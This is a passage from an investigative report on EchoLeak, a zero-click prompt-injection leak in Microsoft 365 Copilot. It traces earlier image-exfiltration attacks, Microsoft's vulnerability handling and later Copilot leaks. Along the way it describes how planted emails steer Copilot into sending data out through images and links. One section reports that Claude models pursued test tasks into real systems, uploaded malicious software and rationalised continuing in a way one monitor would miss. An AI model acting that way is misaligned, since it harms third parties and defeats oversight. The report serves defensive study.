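These tests also leave out the kind of leak in EchoLeak. The quarantined model could still write an image address containing secrets from the documents it was given. CaMeL can block this with rules about where data may go, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without such rules.

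### Draft recommendations

Microsoft's developer guide *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* already advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to isolate untrusted content. It warns that layered defenses add complexity, delay and false alarms. The recommendations below therefore favor narrow changes over a complete redesign. Microsoft may have made some of these changes since 2025 without announcing them.

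1. **To Microsoft's Copilot team:** Record which text in the context came from outside the company. When a context contains both outside text and confidential data, don't display any link or image whose address the model wrote. Users would lose some links but keep the text of their answers, and links to internal documents could come from the retrieval record.
2. **To the Microsoft teams that run services on Copilot's allowlist:** Identify every function that fetches outside addresses, and move it to a domain from which the Copilot page can't load images. Repeat the check whenever a service changes.
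3. **To all companies that build assistants with retrieval:** Produce the list of sources from the retrieval system's record, and mark the ones that came from outside.
4. **To researchers who maintain benchmarks such as AgentDojo:** Add attacks that leak data through the displayed answer, and let the attacker adapt to each defense. The published tests of FIDES and CaMeL concentrate on misuse of tools, so they don't measure how well either design would stop an attack like EchoLeak.

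## Which organizational conditions would it examine, and what is publicly known?

After establishing how Copilot's design failed, an investigator would examine what Microsoft already knew about similar attacks, who inside the company was responsible for stopping them, and which flaws its rules required staff to fix first. Most of the evidence is in Microsoft's records. The best public substitute is the correspondence that outside researchers have published about earlier flaws, which includes dates and sometimes quotes Microsoft's replies. This correspondence gives only one side's account, and researchers may be more inclined to publish it when the reporting process has gone badly.

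### Earlier warnings

The general danger was publicly known almost two years before Aim's report. On 1 March 2023, *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (Willison, 2023) linked to a demonstration in which text planted on a website made Microsoft's search chatbot try to coax personal information out of the visitor. Kai Greshake, one of the researchers, told Vice that people had underestimated how much language models need boundaries between trusted and untrusted input.

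That attack still depended on persuading the user to do something, but Johann Rehberger soon found one that didn't. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog, explains how a comment on a web page could make the chatbot write an image whose address contained a summary of the conversation. The browser requested the image automatically, as it did in EchoLeak. Microsoft's June 2023 fix seems to have included an allowlist that let the page load images from only four Bing addresses, far fewer than Microsoft 365 Copilot's list covered.

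Rehberger found the same kind of leak in Azure AI Playground, where developers try out models. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, Microsoft apparently repaired it by inserting a space into the Markdown for an image, so the page no longer rendered it as an image. Like the link filter that Aim later bypassed, this repair depended on how the model wrote the image's Markdown.

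In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced severity rules for flaws in AI systems. Its table of these rules cites work by Greshake and Rehberger under prompt injection, and rates the theft of another user's data without a click as critical. The company therefore had a category for what EchoLeak did.

The closest warning, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot itself. An outsider sent an email with instructions for Copilot to search for other messages, such as one containing a login code. Copilot then put their contents into a link, using characters that the page did not display. The link looked harmless, and the attack worked only if the user clicked it.

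On 17 January 2024 Rehberger reported only the trick with invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He objected that the trick would matter more as part of a longer attack and got no answer. In February he demonstrated the whole attack by stealing sales figures, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. By July the attack had stopped working, and Copilot no longer seemed to display links.

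The filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers may have come from this repair (inferred). If so, Microsoft blocked links written in the common way but not those written in the less common way, which Aim found within a year. An investigator would ask how Microsoft tested the repair and whether anyone tried other ways of writing a link.

More demonstrations followed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, where Michael Bargury of Zenity showed five ways to manipulate Copilot (Fortune, 2024). Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes a video in which a user asked for a summary of an email with hidden instructions, and data then left Copilot.

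Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) invited people to try the scenario against a simulated email assistant from 9 December. The attacker sends an email, the user asks an ordinary question about a project, and the assistant may retrieve the attacker's message along with the others. The announcement noted that the techniques "might be applicable to real systems." Unlike Aim, contestants had to make the assistant use one of its tools, so the contest did not test leaks through images.

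The LLMail-Inject contest had 40 levels, each combining a model, a defense and a retrieval setup. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the two best teams each solved 36. Contestants knew which defense they faced but couldn't see the model's answers. One success was enough to solve a level, so the scores are weak evidence of how often an attack would work. The contest ended in February 2025, after Aim's report, so its results could have helped Microsoft repair the flaw but not prevent it.

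A draft finding on prior knowledge would read:

- **Established:** Before January 2025 Microsoft knew that an outsider's email could give Copilot instructions, and that a chatbot could leak data through an image.
- **Unknown:** Whether anyone at Microsoft had considered combining these with an allowed service that fetches outside addresses, and whether the people who maintained Copilot knew of the earlier reports.

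Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Someone who knows how EchoLeak worked can pick out the few reports that resemble it, but Microsoft's staff had to judge them among many others. An investigator would need to see the other reports from the same period before concluding that these should have stood out.

### Four months to a repair

Rehberger's posts also give dates for Microsoft's repairs. One post, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, covers a data leak through images in the programming assistant of Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. GitHub replied that it was already tracking the problem. Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, called the flaw "the same vulnerability we see time and time again."

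| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 |
| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 51 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, invisible characters | 10 February 2024 (whole attack) | By 2 July 2024 | At most 143 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | 12 June 2024 | 108 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 |

Repairing EchoLeak took longer than the two repairs of 2023 but about as long as those of 2024. That doesn't look unusual for a Microsoft assistant, though Gruss's complaint that Microsoft was unusually slow may be fair by the standards of ordinary software. Five cases, four of them from one researcher, are too few to establish how long the company normally takes.

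The staged repair is harder to judge. Gruss's account to Goldman suggests the April fix fell short. Reddy and Gujral describe the same events as "staged remediation," which could mean Microsoft planned from the start to make the repair in steps. Microsoft has not said which account is right. An incomplete first fix can be good practice if it quickly closes the most dangerous route, but it is more worrying if the engineers believed it was complete.

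It is also unknown whether Microsoft used a temporary measure, such as blocking all images on the Copilot page until the full fix was ready.

The longer the repair took, the longer customers were exposed to anyone else who discovered the attack. The repair time did not create the flaw, and no victim is known, so the draft lists it as an "other factor that increased risk" (inferred). Microsoft's work continued after publication, and on 11 June it told Goldman that it was still adding "defense-in-depth measures."

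### Who was responsible for the exit?

Gruss said it took time to involve the right teams, possibly because the attack entered through Copilot and sent data out through Teams or SharePoint. Staff who knew only one of these products could have considered their own part acceptable, because a preview service has to fetch outside addresses and the Copilot page has to load images.

Microsoft received a report about a flaw in Teams link previews in March 2021. *MS Teams* (2021), by the security company Positive Security, describes how the preview service would request any address it received, including addresses inside Microsoft's own network. Microsoft replied that it "will not be fixing this vulnerability in the current version," and the problem was still there when Positive Security tested again that December. The preview service's address has the same distinctive path as the one in EchoLeak,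 so the two were probably parts of the same system (inferred).

In its 2021 report, Positive Security was worried that outsiders could use the service to probe Microsoft's internal network. The obvious fix, blocking internal addresses, would not have stopped Teams from contacting an attacker's server on the public internet. Microsoft's decision not to fix the problem therefore fails the ATSB's test for a contributing factor. The report did show, however, that the service checked very little before making a request, which would have been useful to someone deciding which domains Copilot should trust.

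Microsoft judged this report much as it judged Rehberger's report on invisible characters in January 2024. Both times it assessed a single weakness, found limited harm and closed the report. Its bounty rules for AI, as revised in November 2024, make some allowance for combinations, since they exclude redirects "unless combined with another vulnerability to produce a more severe vulnerability." But the finder has to supply the combination, and an outsider can't easily know which weaknesses Microsoft has on file for its other products.

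The draft therefore lists Microsoft's practice of assessing weaknesses separately as another factor that increased risk (inferred), although two cases almost three years apart are weak evidence of a general practice. It is unknown who maintained Copilot's allowlist or whether the Teams staff knew that the Copilot page trusted their service.

### What the severity rules and rewards favored

A company that receives more vulnerability reports than it can handle at once has to rank them. Under Microsoft's severity rules for AI, an injection that steals another user's data is critical if it needs no user interaction and important if it needs some, such as a click. Microsoft treats an injection that only changes the model's output as a content issue and assesses it separately.

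Under these rules, Microsoft would probably rate the link and SharePoint versions of Aim's attack as important, because the victim had to click a link or accept an invitation, respectively, and only the Teams version as critical. All three versions used the same influence over the model. When customers have nothing to do, Microsoft has promised to publish only critical cloud flaws, so the public might never have received a CVE if Aim had stopped at the link version (inferred).

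Clicks matter because an attack that needs one will succeed less often. But a rating based on the finished attack also depends on how much work the finder has done. Someone else may be able to develop a stronger attack from the same weakness, as Aim did after its own first version.

The rules also give Microsoft a basis for declining reports. In November 2025 it told the security company Checkmarx that an image leak in Copilot Chat was not a vulnerability, partly because the attack needed "multiple non-default user actions" and did not work reliably. Checkmarx disagrees. Its *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* includes Microsoft's reply, which cites the severity rules and says the company has passed the report to its engineers. The demonstration took a secret from a programmer's working environment, so it differs from an email attack that can reach any office worker.

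Bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, follow the same ratings. In late 2024, Microsoft's AI bounty paid up to $30,000 for a critical prompt injection, up to $12,000 for an important one and nothing for a moderate one. Researchers thus had a reason to keep working until an attack needed no click from the user, but little reason to report a weakness they couldn't yet exploit. In February 2025, Microsoft partly changed this by introducing rewards of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws, and it added more of its consumer products to the program (*Exciting updates to the Copilot AI Bounty Program*, 2025).

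The AI bounty did not list Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that holds companies' data. Microsoft directed reports on "related online services" to a separate program for Microsoft 365, so a reward may still have been possible in January 2025. But later that year, Adam Logue reported another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and received no reward because the product was outside the bounty's scope, according to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*.

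In February 2026, Microsoft launched a bounty specifically for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but opened it only to participants in a hacking event and closed it after a month. It offered up to $8,000 for a critical flaw that involved manipulating the model's answers or disclosing information, and up to $20,000 for one that involved command injection or a dangerous server-side fetch. EchoLeak could have fit all four types, and under the rules Microsoft pays the highest award that applies.

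It is unknown whether Microsoft paid Aim. Aim's commercial interest in publicity gave it a reason to look for flaws in Copilot even without a reward. A clearer bounty might have attracted someone else sooner, but no public evidence supports the 66 percent confidence that the ATSB's test requires. The draft therefore leaves the bounty out of its list of factors.

### Could customers have changed a setting?

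Public accounts disagree about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation." Windows Central's headline, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, suggests that a different configuration would have been safe. The claim about the default configuration comes from Gruss, who told Cybersecurity Dive that it had left most organizations at risk.

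Aim Security contradicted itself on this point. On a Q&A page, the company also blames the default configuration and adds that organizations could "configure Copilot to not attend to external emails." Reddy and Gujral write, without naming a source, that Microsoft's patches "reportedly" introduced such options.

Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026) announces a control that keeps outsiders' emails away from Copilot. Microsoft published the notice in May 2026 and scheduled a public preview for June, about thirteen months after it fixed EchoLeak. The control is off unless an administrator turns it on. Microsoft first planned the general release for July 2026, then moved it to January 2027 and later to June 2027. Office 365 IT Pros called the control a sensible addition but said the preview had "a few rough edges."

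A second control relies on the sensitivity labels that companies attach to confidential material. Microsoft documentation from March 2025 describes a preview that let administrators stop Copilot from using the contents of labeled items in its answers. If Dana's company had labeled the Norwood memo and used this control, Copilot could not have summarized the memo for her, and the attacker could not have stolen the memo's contents from the conversation. Microsoft did not extend the control to labeled emails until June 2025, after the repair, according to its *MC1088731* (2025). Even then, the control was a poor defense against the attack itself, because an outsider's email would not normally carry the company's label.

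The draft findings on customers' part are:

- **Established:** While the flaw was open, at least some administrators could keep labeled material out of Copilot's answers, which would have limited what an attacker could take.
- **Inferred:** No setting could have kept outsiders' emails away from Copilot while employees went on using it with their mailboxes. Ravia's claim is therefore correct about preventing the attack, and customers' configuration was not a contributing factor.
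- **Unknown:** Which setting Aim's other page had in mind.

The phrase "default configuration" is accurate in that Copilot read outside email unless something stopped it, but it could wrongly suggest that administrators had failed to change a setting. Microsoft has since made one defense automatic for some customers. Its *MC1422060* (2026) says that, from July 2026, its email security service quarantines messages it identifies with high confidence as prompt injections.

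### Microsoft's own review

Microsoft has probably already answered some of these questions internally. In a post about flaws in its cloud services, Aanchal Gupta, a corporate vice president at the Microsoft Security Response Center, wrote that staff look for variants and root causes while they prepare a fix, then hold a post-incident review "to identify issues and improve our processes." This was Microsoft's practice before it changed its CVE policy in 2024, and the company may have changed the procedure since.

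If Microsoft followed this procedure, it reviewed EchoLeak, and the further problems found in May may have come from its search for variants. Both points are inferences. No results of such a review are publicly known. The closest public document is Microsoft's general article on prompt injection from July 2025.

Similarly, Rehberger asked Microsoft to share how it had fixed the 2024 flaw so that other companies could learn from it, and received no reply. Microsoft may have had good reasons, since a detailed explanation could help attackers find what the fix had missed. That concern is weaker for organizational lessons. For instance, a statement that the first fix had covered only one way of writing a link would help another company plan its tests and would give an attacker little that Aim had not already published.

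### A finding the evidence cannot support

Many readers would expect the report to conclude that Microsoft rushed Copilot to market and neglected security. This is plausible because Microsoft was competing to put AI into office software, the same kind of leak kept appearing in its products, and a US government review board had criticized its security culture in 2024 after an unrelated break-in.

None of this establishes that release pressure affected the decisions behind EchoLeak. Willison's list of products with similar leaks includes ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q. Every company may have been rushing, or the problem may have been hard and nobody yet knew how to solve it. The public evidence fits both explanations about equally well.

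Internal records could show whether release pressure or a mistaken technical judgment contributed to the flaw. An investigator would look for a launch review in which someone had raised the danger of emails from outsiders, and for the managers' reason for going ahead. Evidence that managers had postponed a safeguard to meet a release date would support a finding of release pressure, while evidence that security staff had examined the design and considered the classifier sufficient would point to a mistaken judgment. Without such records, investigators following the ATSB's method would leave release pressure out of their findings, because they must first show that a factor existed.

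### Draft recommendations

1. **To the Microsoft Security Response Center:** Before closing a report on an AI product as low severity, check whether known weaknesses in other Microsoft products could complete the attack. Keep the report on file and reassess it when a missing part turns up. To limit the work, start with reports about getting instructions into a model's context or getting data out of it.
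2. **To the executive in charge of Microsoft 365 Copilot:** Make one person responsible for every route by which data can leave a Copilot answer, including routes through services that other teams run. Give that person the authority to close a route temporarily while those teams prepare a repair, even if some features stop working.
3. **To Microsoft's senior security leadership:** Publish a summary of the post-incident review for every critical flaw in an AI product once the repair is complete. Explain which earlier reports resembled the flaw, what any first fix missed and how the company discovered the gap, and leave out the names of individual employees.

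## What has an outside investigation added before, and who could do one now?

After hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, in 2023, a US government review board spent about seven months investigating how they did it. Microsoft also published its own explanations of the break-in, so readers can compare the vendor's account with an outside investigator's, which they can't do for EchoLeak.

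### How the attackers read government email

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

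When someone signs in to their email, Microsoft's identity service issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The mail service lets the holder in if the signature is valid. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge tokens. Microsoft intended that key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Exchange Online let the forged tokens also open the mailboxes of companies and government departments.

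The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid extra for a log of access to its mailboxes, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual entries.

### Microsoft's explanation and its correction

In its first post, on 11 July 2023, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had blocked the attackers, who had reached about 25 organizations, and that customers did not need to do anything. Like the EchoLeak advisory, the post mainly told customers whether they had to act.

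Three days later Microsoft (2023) added a technical analysis that listed dozens of internet addresses security teams could look for in their logs. The company wrote that it had "identified the root cause," although it was still investigating how the attackers had obtained the key.

Microsoft gave a fuller account on 6 September in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). It wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. These snapshots should leave out secret keys, but a timing error had left the signing key in this one. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, and the attackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to it. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the "most probable mechanism."

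The September post also explained why a consumer key could open business mail. Developers had wrongly assumed that a shared code library checked which kind of account a key was for. A safety investigation would look for this sort of detail.

Many security specialists liked the post. The Stack's *A powerful key was stolen from one of the world's largest companies* quotes a former National Security Agency employee who thought the post had "reset the bar" for openness about incidents. Wiz, a cloud security company, also praised Microsoft's openness in its *Storm-0558 Update*, but found that the post raised as many questions as it answered.

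Microsoft had no evidence for the post's central claim, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realized soon after publication that the post was inaccurate and told the board so in November 2023, but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024. Even then, its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out of the protected system and that the attackers had reached it through the engineer's account.

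### What the board added

The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together government officials and specialists from private organizations. It gathered information from 20 organizations, including Microsoft, several victims and competing cloud companies. Its report came out on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

| Subject | Microsoft's three posts | The board's report |
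|---|---|---|
| Victims | About 25 organizations and related consumer accounts | 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts |
| How the attackers got the key | Probably from a crash dump; corrected in March 2024 | Unknown |
| Why a key from 2016 still worked | Not explained | Microsoft had stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 |
| Why it opened business mail | Developers relied on a check that the library did not make | Much the same |
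| Practices at other cloud companies | None | Google, Amazon and Oracle |
| Addresses and other traces to search for | Long lists | None |
| Advice | Update some software at the next maintenance | 25 recommendations |

The third row contains the most important organizational finding. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed it. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped altogether after a major outage linked to that process. Microsoft already had an automatic process for business keys and intended to extend it to consumer keys, but hadn't done so. It also had no alert for keys that were too old.

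The board judged that the key would no longer have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had handled these matters differently. This reasoning resembles the ATSB's test for a contributing factor, and it depended on facts from inside the company. It is understandable that staff would stop a procedure linked to an outage, and another company might do the same, so the finding is useful well beyond Microsoft.

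The comparison with other cloud companies helped the board judge whether better protection had been feasible. Google recorded many of the passes it issued in a database, which lets a service reject a forged pass even if the signature is valid. Amazon gave each customer's users separate keys, so one stolen key would give access to much less. The board found that at least one large provider already used each of the safeguards it recommended.

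A similar comparison for EchoLeak might make Microsoft look better, since Google's and Amazon's assistants had leaks like it. Public evidence isn't enough to tell, because outsiders know about the leaks that researchers found but little about the safeguards that worked.

The board also documented how Microsoft handled its mistaken explanation. Microsoft first told the board that the errors were "not material." When the board asked in writing about plans for a correction, the company answered that describing them would disclose legally privileged information. It published the correction after repeated questions, as the board was finishing its review.

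The board disagreed that the errors were immaterial. Customers who believed the September post would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. But neither they nor Microsoft knew how the key had been stolen, so they could not know whether someone could steal another the same way.

This episode is a reason to check Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers, though not a reason to think it false. Microsoft had published a confident conclusion without adequate evidence and left it in place after learning of the problem, and outside specialists could not easily tell that the evidence was inadequate. An investigator would therefore ask for the EchoLeak statement and the searches it was based on.

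Some of the board's 25 recommendations concerned this kind of communication. It asked cloud companies to tell customers early in an investigation what they know and don't know, and to correct significant errors promptly. Other recommendations were technical, such as replacing keys automatically. The board also suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

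The board's report has weaknesses. Many of its footnotes cite only a meeting with Microsoft or an anonymized source, so readers cannot trace those facts. Participation was voluntary, and the board thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation. The board never discovered how the attackers stole the key, because Microsoft did not have the logs that could have shown it.

It also differs from an air accident report by openly criticizing the company involved. It calls Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and describes a "cascade" of avoidable errors. Its conclusion about the culture is based partly on a separate Russian break-in that the investigation did not cover.

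### What Microsoft changed afterwards

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Microsoft President Testifies on Past Security Failures, Accountability Measures* (2024) describes a hearing the committee held after the report. Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Smith (2024), in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, counted 16 recommendations that applied to the company, four addressed to Microsoft alone and 12 to all cloud providers. The other nine were mostly for US government agencies.

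It is harder to tell which changes the report caused. According to Smith, Microsoft began its reforms in the summer of 2023 after examining its own shortcomings, then expanded them twice in 2024, first after the Russian break-in and again after the board's report. The last column of the table is inferred from the dates and from what Microsoft wrote about each change.

| Change | Date | Likely influence of the board |
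|---|---|---|
| Launch of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program | November 2023 | Not a result of the report, which came later |
| Correction of the crash-dump explanation | March 2024 | Strong, since the board had repeatedly asked about it |
| Part of senior leaders' pay tied to security goals | May 2024 | Partial; Microsoft cited both the report and the Russian break-in |
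| Goal of keeping security logs for two years and giving customers six months of them | May 2024 | Probable; the board had recommended a six-month minimum |
| CVEs for critical cloud flaws that need no customer action | June 2024 | Possible |
| Signing keys moved to more secure systems and replaced automatically | September 2024 | Partial; Microsoft had begun strengthening key storage earlier |

The entries on pay and logs come from *Security above all else* (Bell, 2024), a post by Microsoft's head of security. The last entry comes from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

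The change in CVE policy matters most for EchoLeak, because without it Microsoft would probably not have published an advisory. The board had recommended that cloud companies disclose all their vulnerabilities through the CVE program, even those that customers can't fix. Less than three months after the report appeared, Microsoft announced that it would do so for critical ones. Its announcement cites new CVE program rules and the Secure Future Initiative but does not mention the board. The earlier investigation may therefore have contributed to the EchoLeak advisory (inferred).

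Microsoft adopted a narrower rule than the board had proposed. Under the board's recommendation, the gap Korman found in Copilot's audit log would have received a CVE.

Most evidence about Microsoft's progress comes from Microsoft. In one progress report, Microsoft described five of 28 security objectives as nearly complete and 11 as significantly advanced. A separate Microsoft table reports "high coverage" for a check on whether the company issued the passes its services accept. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) shows the program was still running more than two years after the board's report.

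In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, board member Joyce (2024) also credits Microsoft with significant effort. The date given is 6 April 2024, four days after the board's report was published. If that date is right, the effort Joyce had seen can hardly have been a response to the published report. The board had recommended a more independent check, in which CISA would ask large providers every year which safeguards they used and publish the answers.

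EchoLeak came to light in January 2025, while this program was under way. Smith had told Congress that Microsoft's chief executive considered security even more important than the company's work on AI. The program concentrated on matters such as sign-in systems, networks and logs, and none of the detailed goals in Bell's post concerns language models, so it would be unfair to conclude from EchoLeak that the program had failed. But the program also made a general promise that security would come first in the design of any product, and an investigator would ask whether anyone had applied that promise to Copilot's handling of outside email.

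### Why EchoLeak would be a different investigation

The board assessed that Storm-0558 worked for a foreign state, and the group had read senior officials' email. This gave the US government an obvious reason to investigate, and the secretary of homeland security announced the review within two months of the intrusion's discovery. EchoLeak's known attackers were researchers, and it has no known victims, so a government board with limited staff might reasonably have chosen another case.

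In 2023, the State Department also had its own mailbox log as evidence, and investigators obtained a copy of a server that the attackers had rented. But the Commerce Department had not bought the more expensive license, so Microsoft had no detailed logs of earlier access to give it. Customers looking for signs of EchoLeak would similarly depend on Microsoft, because the final request came from a Teams server.

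The main uncertainty is different too. In 2023, investigators knew that attackers had stolen email but not how they had obtained the key. Aim has documented the EchoLeak method well, and the open questions are whether anyone else used it and why Microsoft's safeguards had gaps. An investigation might therefore make faster progress on the technical causes than the board did, if Microsoft agreed to take part. The company cooperated in 2023 under pressure from the government and powerful customers, and a near miss creates much less pressure.

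### What happened to the review board

The board no longer has any members. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that it was set up in February 2022 under an order from President Biden, with staff support and funding from CISA. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on its advisory committees. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the department's memo, which said the reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources."

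At that time the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. A dismissed member said the review was in its early stages. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) also quotes Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring. Moussouris expected any new members to have to start again, because reading notes from the interviews would not replace having attended them.

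On 30 May 2025, four Democratic senators wrote to the department asking it to restore the board, arguing that its absence had weakened preparations against cyberattacks (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Aim published EchoLeak twelve days later. No successor appears to have taken over the board's work.

### Would the law require a report?

Incident-reporting laws do little to fill this gap because they generally apply only after an attack or failure has affected someone. EchoLeak was a repaired flaw with no known victim. The last column below is inferred from the public facts.

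| Law | What a company must report | Would it cover EchoLeak? |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | A breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | No |
| EU NIS2 directive on cybersecurity | A significant incident | No; reports of near misses are voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, with reporting duties from September 2026 | A product flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | No |
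| EU AI Act | A serious incident, defined by harm such as injury or major disruption | No |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | A substantial incident at an organization the law covers, once CISA's detailed rules apply | No; it excludes events that threatened data without actually compromising it |

The table describes the laws as adopted. The European Commission proposed changes to several of them in November 2025, so some details may have changed.

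NIS2 comes closest. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but did not, which fits EchoLeak reasonably well, but it lets companies decide whether to report one. All of these answers would change if someone found a victim. A company whose employees' personal data had leaked would probably have to report the breach, so the thoroughness of Microsoft's search matters here too.

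A duty to report would not guarantee an investigation. European data protection authorities can demand information from companies and audit them without waiting for a reported breach, so one of them could examine how Copilot handles personal data. Because these authorities can also impose fines, Microsoft's engineers might speak less freely to them than to an air accident investigator. The authority would also focus more on whether Microsoft had complied with the law than on lessons for other designers.

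### Anthropic's investigation of itself

An AI developer can also investigate its own systems' failures and publish the result. The AI company Anthropic did this in 2026 after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet.

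Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and said they involved the test environment of an outside company, Irregular. In September Anthropic published a much longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and revised the explanation of the first three.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this judgment had relied too much on the models' own statements. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

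The evidence for this went beyond the models' written reasoning. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public collection of programs, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's staff reran the model from points partway through the incident and changed the information it saw. Making the internet look more real did not meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also found that separate copies of the model, given the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize a real system.

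Anthropic disclosed several facts that reflect badly on its safeguards. Its pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehavior this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company also looked for a root cause in its training but found no single cause. Microsoft has published nothing comparable about how its injection classifier performed against Aim's email.

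Outsiders could check only some of this. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can compare its interpretation with what the model wrote and did. The organizations whose systems the models entered can check their own records. But the public has to trust Anthropic's claim that it found no other incident of similar severity among roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them, about two percent, and Claude itself reviewed those.

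METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, received much wider access. Under its agreement with Anthropic, it can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic still chose the investigator and negotiated the terms, which a government board would not have allowed.

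METR's involvement improved the record before METR had published any findings. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed, and these contained the fourth incident. Microsoft's correction in 2024 also came after questions from the review board. Both companies found or published something important while outsiders were examining their work, though Anthropic revised its explanation within two months and Microsoft took more than six.

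Government testers can also report incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, from its own tests of Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Because the institute ran the test, it did not depend on the developer to disclose the incident.

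Microsoft could make an agreement like METR's for EchoLeak without any new law. An outside investigator would need access to the company's records and engineers, and the right to publish conclusions that Microsoft disputes. The goal in Bell's post is to keep security logs for at least two years, so Microsoft could start deleting logs from January 2025 in January 2027. It is unknown whether that goal covers logs of the Teams service's outgoing requests, or whether Microsoft has saved any of these records separately.

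## Did the same weaknesses return in later Copilot leaks?

The draft investigation found that nothing effectively limited what an outsider's text could do once it was in Copilot's context, and that Copilot's allowlist included services that would contact any address they were given. If those conditions persisted, later leaks would probably resemble EchoLeak. In 2026 researchers published Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak, four more sets of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. None has any known victims.

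ReLeak has three rows in the table because each of its attack chains used a different exit and has its own CVE number.

| Leak | Product | Clicks | Way in | Way out | CVE | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 1 | Link containing a prompt | Copilot's own web requests | None named by Varonis | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | 1 | Link containing a prompt | Image requested through Bing | CVE-2026-42824 | Unknown | By June 2026 |
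| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | 1 | Link containing a prompt | Copilot's own web requests | CVE-2026-24301 | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | Email | Image requested through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | Email | Link in a file Copilot wrote | CVE-2026-124132 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
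| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | Email | Program that Copilot ran | CVE-2026-78501 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

Most of the public evidence comes from two companies. Varonis found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, and Cato AI Labs found ReLeak. Cato AI Labs was called Aim Labs when it found EchoLeak. Red Hot Cyber gives the dates when Reprompt was reported and fixed, and Windows Central (2026) gives the same month for the report and the same day for the fix.

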